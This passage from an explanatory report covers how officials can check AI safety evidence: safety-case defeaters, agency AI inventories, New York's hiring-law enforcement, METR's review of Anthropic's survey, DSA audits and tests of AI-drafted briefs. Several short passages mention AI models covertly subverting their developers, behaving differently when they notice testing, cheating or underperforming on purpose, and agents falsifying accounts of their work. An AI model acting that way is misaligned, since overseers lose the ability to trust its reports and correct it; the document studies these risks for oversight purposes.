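People who write safety cases usually want to use the system, and they begin with the conclusion that it is safe. This makes it easy to collect supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Readers can fall into the same habit, because a clear argument leads them to check whether each step follows rather than look for what the author left out. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff advised against stopping the hacking test. Confirmation bias may have affected them, because the alert fitted their belief that the test was going normally.

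One remedy is to state defeaters, facts that would make a claim false or break the link between a claim and its evidence. For the chatbot's third claim, one defeater would be "An update gives the chatbot access to the claims database." The office would have to record how it ruled this out and who would find out if that changed. A non-technical reviewer can check whether each defeater has an answer, and can often suggest new ones. For example, caseworkers would probably think of people who never apply sooner than engineers would.

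A list of defeaters can still omit an important one. thezvi worries about what he calls the "enumeration pattern" in OpenAI's approach to the risks that remain after safeguards, presumably because a list covers only the dangers someone thought of.

Outside reviewers can find some of the problems that a company's own review misses. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after adding safeguards. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. This suggests that OpenAI's review had missed something, though it doesn't prove that restarting was wrong.

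In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work is supposed to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess these four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions.
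2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

A careful official without technical training could notice that the third claim depends on the fourth. If monitors can't recognise the reasoning behind subversion, a record of no attempts might only mean that the monitors missed them. The official should therefore read the findings on the fourth claim first.

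Apollo's independence also has limits. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects what readers can judge. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

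### Acting early or waiting for proof

Most of these documents are supposed to help governments decide whether stricter rules are necessary. In making that decision, governments risk either entrenching a bad rule or acting too late, which Singer and colleagues describe as an evidence dilemma. Casper and colleagues warn against demanding too much proof before acting, but they also argue that regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and debate the risks of AI. They list 15 goals that would serve this aim and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more.

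An invented example shows when evidence is worth paying for. A rule would cost $20 million a year and prevent an accident that would cost $500 million. Officials think the yearly chance of the accident is either 1% or 5%, and consider both equally likely. The average is 3%, so the expected loss without the rule is $15 million a year. That is less than the rule would cost, so they decide to wait.

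Now suppose developers' disclosures would reveal the true figure. If it is 1%, officials still wait, at an expected loss of $5 million. If it is 5%, waiting would have an expected loss of $25 million, so they adopt the rule for $20 million. The average cost falls from $15 million to $12.5 million, so the disclosures are worth up to $2.5 million a year. They are worth nothing if officials can't understand them well enough to tell 1% from 5%, or would never adopt the rule.

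The example also supports Casper and colleagues' warning. If the true chance of the accident were 5% a year, a legislature that waited for it to happen before acting would wait 20 years on average, and its proof would be a $500 million loss. But a legislature that adopted the rule at once and never reviewed it would overpay by $15 million every year if the true chance were 1%.

SB 53 includes a modest safeguard against its rules becoming entrenched. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The law doesn't require the department to assess whether the disclosures have helped anyone make a decision.

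Safety cases could make missing evidence a reason to delay a release, because the developer has to prove that a system is safe, rather than the regulator having to prove that it is dangerous before restricting it. OpenAI's leaders moved towards this approach in a proposal reported on 1 December. They suggested that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability, but left open how to enforce this and what role governments would have. They favour setting the levels by combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI calculates its published perplexity figures with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. A regulator might therefore have to trust the developer's own measurement to know when the proof was due.

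## How do public agencies follow the AI systems they use themselves?

An agency that runs its own AI system can re-check the system's decisions, question the staff who use it, and switch it off, all without waiting for a developer's risk report. But the vendor often holds the technical records, and the official who answers for the system may have little more than a figure from a sales brochure. Governments have introduced several standard documents to help, some written for officials and others mainly for the public.

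### Fact sheets, inventories and public records

The GovAI Coalition, which is unrelated to the think tank GovAI, is a group of American public agencies started by the city of San José. It offers a fact sheet template in which vendors describe a product's purpose, data and performance. The coalition's *Guide to Measuring AI Performance* (2024) explains the technical metrics that vendors often include in these fact sheets. It also suggests that agencies consider things a metric can't capture, such as privacy, user satisfaction and how easy the model is to update.

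Memo M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires most US federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of the AI they use. It adds duties for "high-impact" AI, which roughly means systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them afterwards, train staff and give people a way to appeal. If a high-impact system doesn't meet the requirements and has no waiver, the agency must stop using it. An agency head can therefore suspend a system because nobody is monitoring it, without proving that it has harmed anyone.

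In the UK, central government departments publish algorithmic transparency records in a common format. Each record starts with a short, plain description of the tool, then gives more detail on its data, risks and role in decisions. This two-part format resembles the two reader modes of Evaluation Cards, except that officials write both parts. Australian agencies publish a transparency statement about their use of AI as a whole.

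| Format | Who writes it | What an official can do with it | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI Coalition fact sheet | Vendor | Compare products, and write the promised performance into the contract | How the product performs on the agency's own cases |
| US federal inventory | Agency | Find out which systems exist and which need extra checks | How well each system works now |
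| UK transparency record | Department that uses the tool | See how another department uses a similar tool, and whom to ask about it | Whether performance has changed since publication |
| Australian transparency statement | Agency | Find the agency's general policy and a contact | How often any particular system makes mistakes |

The most sensitive systems may not appear in any of these documents. Australia's policy exempts defence and intelligence bodies, and *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) argues that sensitive government uses of AI are generally the least likely to be disclosed.

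### From an accuracy figure to a rule for suspending the system

The GovAI Coalition's guide lists a "good range" for each common metric but warns that the right range depends on the use. The range is 85% to 100% for accuracy, and 70% to 100% for precision and for recall (the share of relevant cases that the system finds). The guide doesn't convert these percentages into numbers of people, so the example below is invented.

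A state agency buys a tool that decides who qualifies for housing benefit. The vendor's fact sheet gives its accuracy as 95%. The agency receives 10,000 applications a month, so it should expect about 500 wrong decisions each month. At 85% accuracy, which is still in the good range, it should expect about 1,500.

The guide recommends asking the vendor which kind of error is more common. Its example is a system that counts hikers in the woods, where mistaking a deer for a hiker matters much less than missing a hiker. Suppose the vendor's answer leads to these monthly figures for the benefits tool.

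| | Tool approves | Tool rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Household qualifies | 5,600 | 400 |
| Household doesn't qualify | 100 | 3,900 |

If the tool's job is to find households that qualify, its precision is 98% and its recall is 93%, both well inside the guide's ranges. Yet it wrongly rejects 400 households a month, or about 1,000 people if the average household has 2.5 members. If the tool had instead made 400 wrong approvals and 100 wrong rejections, its accuracy would still be 95%. The agency would lose more money, but far fewer families would struggle to pay their rent.

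The agency head now has to decide how many wrong rejections are too many. Suppose old files show that caseworkers also wrongly rejected about 400 households a month. She accepts that number from the tool but would suspend the tool at 700 a month.

To estimate the number of wrong rejections, reviewers re-examine 300 randomly chosen rejections each month. They would find about 28 errors in the sample if 400 of 4,300 rejections were wrong, and about 46 if 700 of 4,600 were wrong. If 38 or more errors trigger an alarm, there would be a false alarm in about 3% of months while the number of wrong rejections stayed at 400, and a rise to 700 would be detected about nine times in ten.

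The rule could then read: "If reviewers find 38 or more wrong decisions among 300 rejections, the tool stops rejecting applications the next working day and caseworkers decide instead. The agency head may restart it once the vendor has explained the errors and the tool has passed the same check on past applications."

People without technical training can apply this rule, although someone with statistical training should choose the trigger. The rule also helps with drift, the guide's term for a model's performance getting worse over time. The guide recommends that people outside the system set tolerances to detect drift.

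At half an hour per case, the reviews would take 150 staff hours a month. Counting successful appeals would take less time, but would find only the errors that people challenged. If one in ten wrongly rejected households appealed, the agency would see 40 errors instead of 400.

The rule covers only one of NIST's six monitoring categories, whether the system works as intended. The agency would need other checks to monitor security and to detect caseworkers who approve whatever the tool suggests.

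### What Australian agencies say about monitoring

Australia's standard requires agencies to describe how they monitor their AI and protect the public from harm. For *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026), Pan, Gong and colleagues searched the websites of 173 government bodies in November 2025 and found transparency statements for 101 of them. They found none for the other 72, about four in ten.

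The researchers sorted all 2,923 sentences in the statements into ten categories, such as compliance, monitoring and effects on the public. They found something about monitoring in 92% of statements, but they defined monitoring broadly. A sentence counts if it mentions staff training, an internal policy or a named accountable official, so an agency could be among the 92% without ever having measured an error rate.

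Agencies wrote much more about rules. Every statement mentioned compliance with regulations, in 8.2 passages on average, compared with 3.6 on monitoring.

Agencies that deal with vulnerable people mostly described what they don't use AI for. Services Australia, which pays benefits, stated that it doesn't use AI to process claims and that "final decisions or actions are made by a human". Pan and colleagues note that such statements generally lack detail on how the human oversight works, including how staff review suggestions and how often they overrule them. An official who read only that a human decides couldn't tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything in seconds. A report that "staff reviewed 2,000 suggestions last month and changed 140" would be more useful and just as easy to read.

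The definition of AI also leaves out some systems that could do harm. The Australian Taxation Office, for instance, doesn't count rules-based analytics as AI. A system that learns its rules from data and then applies them as fixed instructions may therefore be left out of the statement, even though it may keep the flaws of the data. Rules that people write can also do great damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme, whose central calculation was a simple average of welfare recipients' income, wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of them in the 2010s.

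Many agencies reported using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. The researchers point out that buying from a large vendor may address risks such as data security, but not the risks from how staff use the tool. One employee might use it to tidy up meeting notes, and another to summarise a sensitive brief for a minister. Small agencies often refer readers to the policies of the larger department that runs their computers, so readers have to consult both the agency's document and the department's.

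The statements are short, with a median of 498 words, but hard to read. By a standard formula based on word and sentence length, the median statement requires a university reading level. The researchers also used GPT-5, a language model, to check whether each statement followed the government's own plain-language advice. None passed for using simple words, and only 5% passed for avoiding jargon.

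Those two results are less certain than the one for length, because the researchers told GPT-5 to be strict and compared its verdicts with a human expert's on only ten statements. Other documents from the same websites scored only slightly better, at 6% and 14%, so most of the problem seems to come from how Australian agencies write in general.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the statements help hold organisations accountable but can't replace checks on the systems themselves. An agency head shouldn't treat a published statement as evidence that someone is monitoring the system.

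### New York's incomplete lists

Public officials need a list of the AI systems in use before they can monitor them. In 2023, New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, criticised New York City's "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing its own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that his follow-up found the city had only partly carried out his recommendations by April 2026. The city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools. It relied on agencies to report their own, and some of its risk assessments were voluntary.

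The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more of their tools, using more tools, or both. A central team could find out by checking a few agencies' contracts and software against the list.

City law also required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026, to assess the tools' risks and set up a process for public complaints. Route Fifty reported in September that the city had budgeted for six positions at the office but had announced nothing further about its work.

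DiNapoli found similar gaps at the state level in 2025. According to Government Technology, state agencies were using AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls and catch fraudulent driving licence applications, among other things. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* quotes him as saying there was "no inventory, limited training, and inadequate safeguards".

### Enforcing a hiring law without technical staff

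New York City's Local Law 144 made a consumer and labour agency responsible for checking technical audits of hiring software. The law has been in force since July 2023 and applies to city agencies as well as private employers (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Anyone who relies heavily on an automated tool to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

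The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8 (40 divided by 50). The law sets no pass mark for this ratio, so enforcement is mostly about whether the employer has a proper audit and has published it.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and also handles complaints about matters such as time off and work schedules. Its *Worker Protection Metrics* list 43 staff in its labour office at the end of 2025, including 18 attorneys, 13 investigators and seven people in data and research. The figures don't show how many of them, if any, dealt with hiring tools.

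DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DiNapoli's office audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies, but the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

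If all 17 are real, the department missed at least 16 of them. That doesn't mean that half of the companies broke the law, because one company can have several problems. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. (Their firm sells services related to such audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

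A lawyer could judge some of these problems without technical help, such as whether an employer has published its results or whether the auditor also sells the tool. Judging the data and methods may require a specialist. The department had help available for both, but according to DLA Piper, the state's auditors found that the department had neither used its own formal "Enforcement Workbook" nor consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when deciding about potential violations.

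The audit shows that officials without technical training missed many problems when they used neither the instructions nor the experts available to them. It doesn't show that such officials can't enforce this kind of law. The city could test this inexpensively by giving the same 32 bias audits to attorneys who use the workbook and counting how many of the 17 problems they find.

The department also looked only at companies that had published a bias audit, so the 32 could not have included a company that used a hiring tool and published nothing. To find such companies, the department relied mainly on complaints. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

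The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. But if most calls go to the wrong place, a low number of complaints is weak evidence of how many employers comply.

The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the technology office, review bias audits more thoroughly, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also declined to fully investigate the 17 potential violations the auditors had found, so the public may never learn how many were real.

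Enforcement may have become stricter since then. *Don't Try This in New York City* (WilmerHale, November 2026) told businesses to expect "more aggressive and sophisticated" enforcement from the department, which has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. Stricter enforcement for hiring tools will depend largely on whether the staff use the workbook and call the technology office.

### FRAME

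A monthly sample can show an agency how often its tool is wrong, but not how the tool changes people's work. For example, caseworkers might spend longer checking its suggestions than they used to spend making the decisions. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, propose a way to measure such effects and turn them into indicators for leaders. Their project, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), is based at Virginia State University.

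They argue that leaders have to make decisions about AI without reliable evidence of what it does in the places they manage. For example, a "hallucination rate" of 11% (the share of answers in which a model makes something up) rarely comes with an explanation of 11% of what, for whom, and under which conditions. It also doesn't measure whether users notice the false answers or pass them on.

A FRAME trial would work as follows.

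1. A sponsor, such as a benefits agency, helps design realistic tasks.
2. Recruited participants do the tasks with the AI system and describe what happened, including where they got confused, corrected the system or gave up. Software also logs each session.
3. A scripted chatbot session runs through the same tasks without people.
4. People and a language model sort both sets of records into the same categories, such as reliance, workarounds and abandonment.
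5. A "metrics hub" turns the results into indicators.

Comparing the second and third steps is meant to show where a system that does well in a scripted test has problems with real users. The indicators fall into six families. The questions below are invented and all concern a benefits chatbot.

| Family | A question it might answer |
|---|---|
| Usage and reach | Which applicants use the chatbot, and which avoid it? |
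| Task and interaction patterns | How often does someone have to correct its answers? |
| Access and performance | Do Spanish speakers need more attempts to get the same answer? |
| Risk and harm signals | When does it give misleading answers, and how much effort does it take to spot them? |
| Organisational value | Do applicants who use it make fewer mistakes on the form? |
| Cultural and societal impact | Do people check its answers less as they get used to it? |

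An agency head could act on most of these answers more easily than on a benchmark score. But the white paper, published in March 2026, describes the infrastructure as still in development and defers the exact formulas for the indicators. It reports no trial results, so it offers no evidence that the indicators are accurate or that officials would make better decisions with them.

To protect private data, FRAME would also recreate an agency's work in a test environment rather than use the agency's own records, if necessary with specialists such as civil servants as participants. Schwartz and Waters describe this as observing AI "in the wild", but test participants don't have a backlog of files or families depending on their answers. People under that pressure might check the system's suggestions less carefully, and an agency would especially want to know whether they do.

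Sponsors would pay for trials and could choose the questions, while the university's policies would govern the methods and what FRAME publishes. A small agency might not be able to afford a trial of its own chatbot, but FRAME plans to publish some headline indicators for free. The agency could compare those with what its staff find when they re-check a few hundred of the chatbot's answers.

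## Who should translate the evidence, and how can officials check the translation?

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report concluding that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It summarised the result in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." An official would probably take this to mean that 16 experts considered the question and all said no.

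METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains what that sentence left out. The survey asked whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five employees initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up and reported that these employees had meant a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model. One of the five never answered the question directly. "Unlikely" was the lowest answer available, and the form defined it as below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would therefore have counted among the "none".

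METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use supported that conclusion. If it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed.

Anyone who translates technical findings for officials has to choose what to leave out. Four kinds of translator do this work, and they differ in their access and interests.

| Translator | What it can usually see | Interests |
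|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything it has recorded, including internal surveys and unreleased models | Selling the model, and avoiding fines and lawsuits |
| Independent evaluator or auditor | Whatever the developer shares or the law entitles it to see | Its reputation, and its continued access or fees |
| Government technical institute | Models that developers let it test, sometimes with safeguards off | Those of a government that may also want a successful AI industry |
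| AI model that drafts the report | The files somebody gives it | Those of whoever chooses its files and instructions |

### Developers

Anthropic itself told METR about the missing answer, and METR expected the company to correct the report. But a developer's interests can affect the evidence before anyone starts writing. Employees read at the start of the survey that it was a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage answers that understated the model's abilities.

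Anthropic also followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. If Anthropic had also questioned the 11 who answered "unlikely", some of them might have changed their answers toward more risk.

Outside checks like this one don't happen automatically. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not.

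### Independent evaluators

METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report in March, on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak without further analysis, partly because the model may have behaved differently when it noticed it was being tested. An official who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have an accurate summary of both reviews, but wouldn't know that METR relied partly on evidence from outside the reports.

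An evaluator can also tell lay officials whether redacted material matters, which they could not check alone. METR (2025) read the full version of an earlier Anthropic report and judged that the public version's redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

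Evaluators accept conditions in return for access. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of the survey, although Anthropic removed nothing, and METR wants to end such vetoes. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, METR (2025) reviewed its methods for testing whether criminals could retrain the model. OpenAI set tighter limits on this review and would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days.

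METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's own table adds up to eight, probably because METR counted one as only partly addressed. In that recommendation, METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High risk. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks but didn't share them. METR also removed a comparison with an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper because OpenAI considered the draft confidential.

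### Auditors paid by the company

Illinois will require large AI developers to hire auditors from 2028. The EU already has a similar rule in its law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA). The largest platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. Critics have found serious weaknesses in the first rounds of these audits.

Holznagel points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the accounting firm EY, when auditing Facebook, agreed not to give opinions on what the law means and let Facebook's owner, Meta, define ambiguous terms. For example, the DSA has a rule on users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's definition of "frequently" starts at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. A favourable finding could therefore mean only that Facebook had followed its own definition. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's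 *From Ambiguity to Accountability* found that key terms varied between audits, so an official can't easily compare two platforms that both passed.

EY also gave no conclusion on 14 provisions that the European Commission was investigating, saying the Commission might hold evidence EY had not seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this omission, which left officials without an outside opinion on the provisions where they most needed one.

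X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, assessed the provisions under investigation and concluded that X had broken some of its risk management duties. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, arguing that they might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. It then hired BDO, which withheld conclusions on those duties, according to Albert in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. Of the 19 companies in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. The change doesn't prove that X was punishing FTI, since some EU audit rules require companies to rotate auditors. But an official would learn less about X from the second audit than from the first.

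*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that AI auditors disclose financial relationships, choose their own criteria, and wait before moving to or from industry jobs. AlgorithmWatch wants funding that doesn't depend on the platforms, and access to unredacted reports for approved researchers. State funding would remove one conflict of interest, but auditors might still rely on a company's own data, which *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) identifies as a problem in some DSA audits. Illinois bars fees that depend on the findings, but that alone wouldn't stop a developer from replacing a critical auditor the following year.

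### Government institutes

Officials have good reason to trust the UK's AISI more than a vendor, because it doesn't sell models or audits and it published unflattering results about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But it probably depends on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models, and it has had to explain an incident in its own July testing. Many officials will also know its work only from news stories, which can omit details such as the number of runs.

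CAISI, its American counterpart, belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American business. That doesn't show that any of its results are slanted, but a procurement officer who compares an American model with a foreign one should still read the test conditions. CAISI's template for evaluation reports could help, because an empty field would show what a translator had left out.

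### AI models that draft reports

AI models already help to read technical evidence. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the reasoning behind GPT-5's answers detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. An official might reasonably want a model to draft the brief as well, but it is hard to know whether the evidence the model cites supports what it writes.

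Yoo (2026) tested this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, a paper for a July workshop. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, received 60 passages from AI laws and policy documents. It had to report who was obliged to do what, quote the passage, cite the evidence supplied and state any uncertainty. It wrote ten reports on each passage, using a different package of evidence for each report, 600 in all.

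One package contained surface evidence, mainly up to five sentences from the passage that a program had chosen by counting words such as "risk" and "compliance". Another contained evidence from inside a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. This internal evidence came in four forms:

1. labels for patterns that became active inside the model, such as "transparency"
2. words the model was leaning towards partway through its processing
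3. changes in its predictions when Yoo altered its internal state
4. plain-language guesses about what the active patterns meant

A third package combined the surface and internal evidence. A control package contained internal evidence from a different passage, but the model was not told about the mismatch. Of the remaining six, one contained only the passage, four contained one kind of internal evidence each, and one contained unreviewed labels.

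Human reviewers first wrote their own account of each passage without seeing any reports. They then scored 240 reports from one to five, one report for each of the four packages on each of the 60 passages. Higher scores are better except for misuse, which measures how far a report read too much into internal evidence, cited it too often or relied on it when it was irrelevant.

| Evidence supplied | Average number of items | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
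|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 3.3 | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 19.7 | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Surface and internal | 23.0 | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong passage | about 20 | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports based on internal evidence alone were about as correct as those based on surface evidence, but less well grounded in 53 of the 60 cases. One passage, from Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, contained a duty of confidentiality and a right to complain. The report based on both kinds of evidence covered both provisions, but the one based on internal evidence alone left out the right to complain. The model still made errors in legal wording when it had both kinds of evidence. In a report on an exception in the EU's AI Act, it wrote "low risk" where the law says "not high risk".

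Reviewers found the combined package the most useful, but the gain over surface evidence was small. It scored higher in 17 cases and lower in three, with 40 ties. It also scored worse on misuse of internal evidence in every case, which was almost inevitable because the reports based on surface evidence alone had no internal evidence to misuse.

The wrong-passage control, in which the pattern labels came from a different passage, is more worrying. In 39 of 60 cases, the report misused the evidence but was still largely correct, scoring four. Only three of those 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak. The model could still read the right passage, so its conclusions were plausible even though the labels it cited didn't support them. It cited 96% of the available labels when they came from the wrong passage and 93% when they came from the right one. An official would therefore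 learn almost nothing about the quality of these reports by counting their citations.

The experiment has important limits. It comes from a single-author workshop paper, covers one kind of task, and uses two small models far behind the best of 2026. The combined package contained seven times as many items as the surface package, so Yoo can't separate the effect of combining evidence from that of having more of it. In a check on 20 of the passages, two reviewers gave the same correctness score only 48% of the time, so the difference between 4.68 and 4.70 isn't meaningful. They agreed much more closely on misuse. Yoo also didn't test whether the reports would fool a human reader.

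A newer model may be better at detecting the wrong evidence. An agency could test its drafting tool by attaching the wrong file to 20 requests and counting how many drafts mention the error. Even if all 20 did, the tool could still miss about one wrong file in seven, by the rule of three.

### Evidence in public comments

Regulators also receive evidence from people who want to influence their decisions. American federal agencies usually invite public comments before they make a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

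The table shows how many citations the model predicts for a comment of typical length and compares how often each group cites research articles.

| Commenter | Citations per comment | Research articles cited, relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | about 8 times |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| Government body | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.1 times (could be chance) |
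| Business | 4.0 | 1 |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent them, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. An official looking for the industry's legal arguments may therefore find more in the association's comment than in its members' comments.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. They describe businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow the options, and civil society groups as closer to "honest brokers", who keep more options open. Citation counts can't fully support these labels, because a campaign group could cite 20 sources that all favour its position, while a company could supply valuable data of its own without citing anything. The researchers didn't examine how commenters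 used their sources or whether the citations influenced regulators. They also excluded comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals.

The self-citation results are more useful for deciding whom to check. About 56% of the commenters in that analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of the 779 made 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Officials should therefore check who wrote the cited source, whatever kind of organisation sent the comment. Peer review is a less practical filter, because 42% of the research citations were to preprints.

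### Better translation or more technical staff

Some of these problems would remain even if every report were well written. A brief covers only the questions its author thought of, but a specialist inside government can ask for the survey form, repeat a test or notice that a result is missing. State auditors, for example, found many potential problems that New York City's consumer department had missed in companies' bias audits. The European Commission also relied on its own legal findings when it fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, as Albert notes.

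Hiring specialists doesn't remove the need for translation. Governments could not hire nearly enough specialists for all the officials who make decisions about AI, and specialists still have to explain their findings to an agency head. Officials can also spot some serious flaws without technical training. For example, anyone who saw Anthropic's survey form could have noticed that its lowest answer option was "below 50%".

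Earlier experiments on officials support both sides. The side-by-side comparisons in Toma and Bell's study suggest that better presentation can help. But the officials in Spohn and colleagues' study paid little attention to the method behind a result. A printed caveat may not help such readers much, but a specialist could remove a weak result before they see it.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, expects plain-language summaries of research papers to add little for policymakers. AI models can already produce similar summaries on demand, and a general summary can't replace a brief that fits the evidence to a policy decision. Writing such a brief requires understanding both the evidence and the decision, which favours translators who work close to the official.

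Bommasani considers the International Scientific Report on AI, a review by 96 experts, the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy. A legislator could use it to learn what researchers know about a risk, but it took many months to write, so a review like it wouldn't help an emergency office on the day of an incident.

No published study seems to have compared the two approaches directly. A government could do so by giving officials 20 reports, ten of them with a planted error, and letting some officials consult a specialist while others received a carefully written brief. Until there is such a study, a small shared team looks like the best compromise. If a state's officials received 2,000 briefs on AI a year, three specialists each checking two a week for 45 weeks could cover 270, or about one in seven. The team could check every brief behind a major decision and a random sample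 of the rest, so that no author could count on escaping a check. But the state would have to require officials to consult the team, because New York's consumer department had technical help available and didn't use it.

### What a lay official can check

Even without a specialist, an official can trace one claim to its source, and should choose the claim on which the decision depends. If three of a report's 20 claims are wrong, checking one at random will find an error only 15% of the time, and checking five will find at least one about 60% of the time. Anyone who looked up "None of the participants" in the system card for Opus 4.6 would have read that five employees first answered differently. The official should check that the source concerns the same model and supports the claim, rather than merely covering the same topic.

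Officials should also ask who measured the result, who chose what to examine, and who could have stopped publication. The same questions apply to the records behind the result. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades evidence about AI agents by who could have falsified it. An agent's own account offers no protection against falsification. Logs that the provider controls are harder for the agent to falsify, but the provider can still alter them. Stronger records reveal any later tampering, and the strongest also make it hard to fabricate an entry.

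Officials can also ask the author what result would have changed the conclusion. If the author can't name one, the test may have had no influence on the conclusion. METR effectively asked OpenAI this question about its High level, and OpenAI did not disclose the thresholds. An official with legal powers could demand to see them, along with proof of when the company wrote them down.

Finally, the official can request a second reading from someone with a different employer and different sources. If an AI model wrote the brief, another copy of the same model is a poor choice, because it will tend to miss the same things. Suppose reader A misses a given error with probability *p*<sub>A</sub> and reader B with probability *p*<sub>B</sub>, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is:

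$$p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

If two readers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5%, and at a correlation of 1 the second reading adds nothing. The official should give the second reader the underlying material and ask for a written conclusion before sharing the original brief, as Yoo did with the human reviewers.

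## Which tools are missing, and can open-source software supply them?

An official who wants to give a second reader the underlying records needs software that can open and search them. Much of this software is open source, so anyone may read, change and reuse the code without paying. But engineers wrote most of it for other engineers. A benefits agency that installed every tool described below would still have to write its own brief for the agency head.

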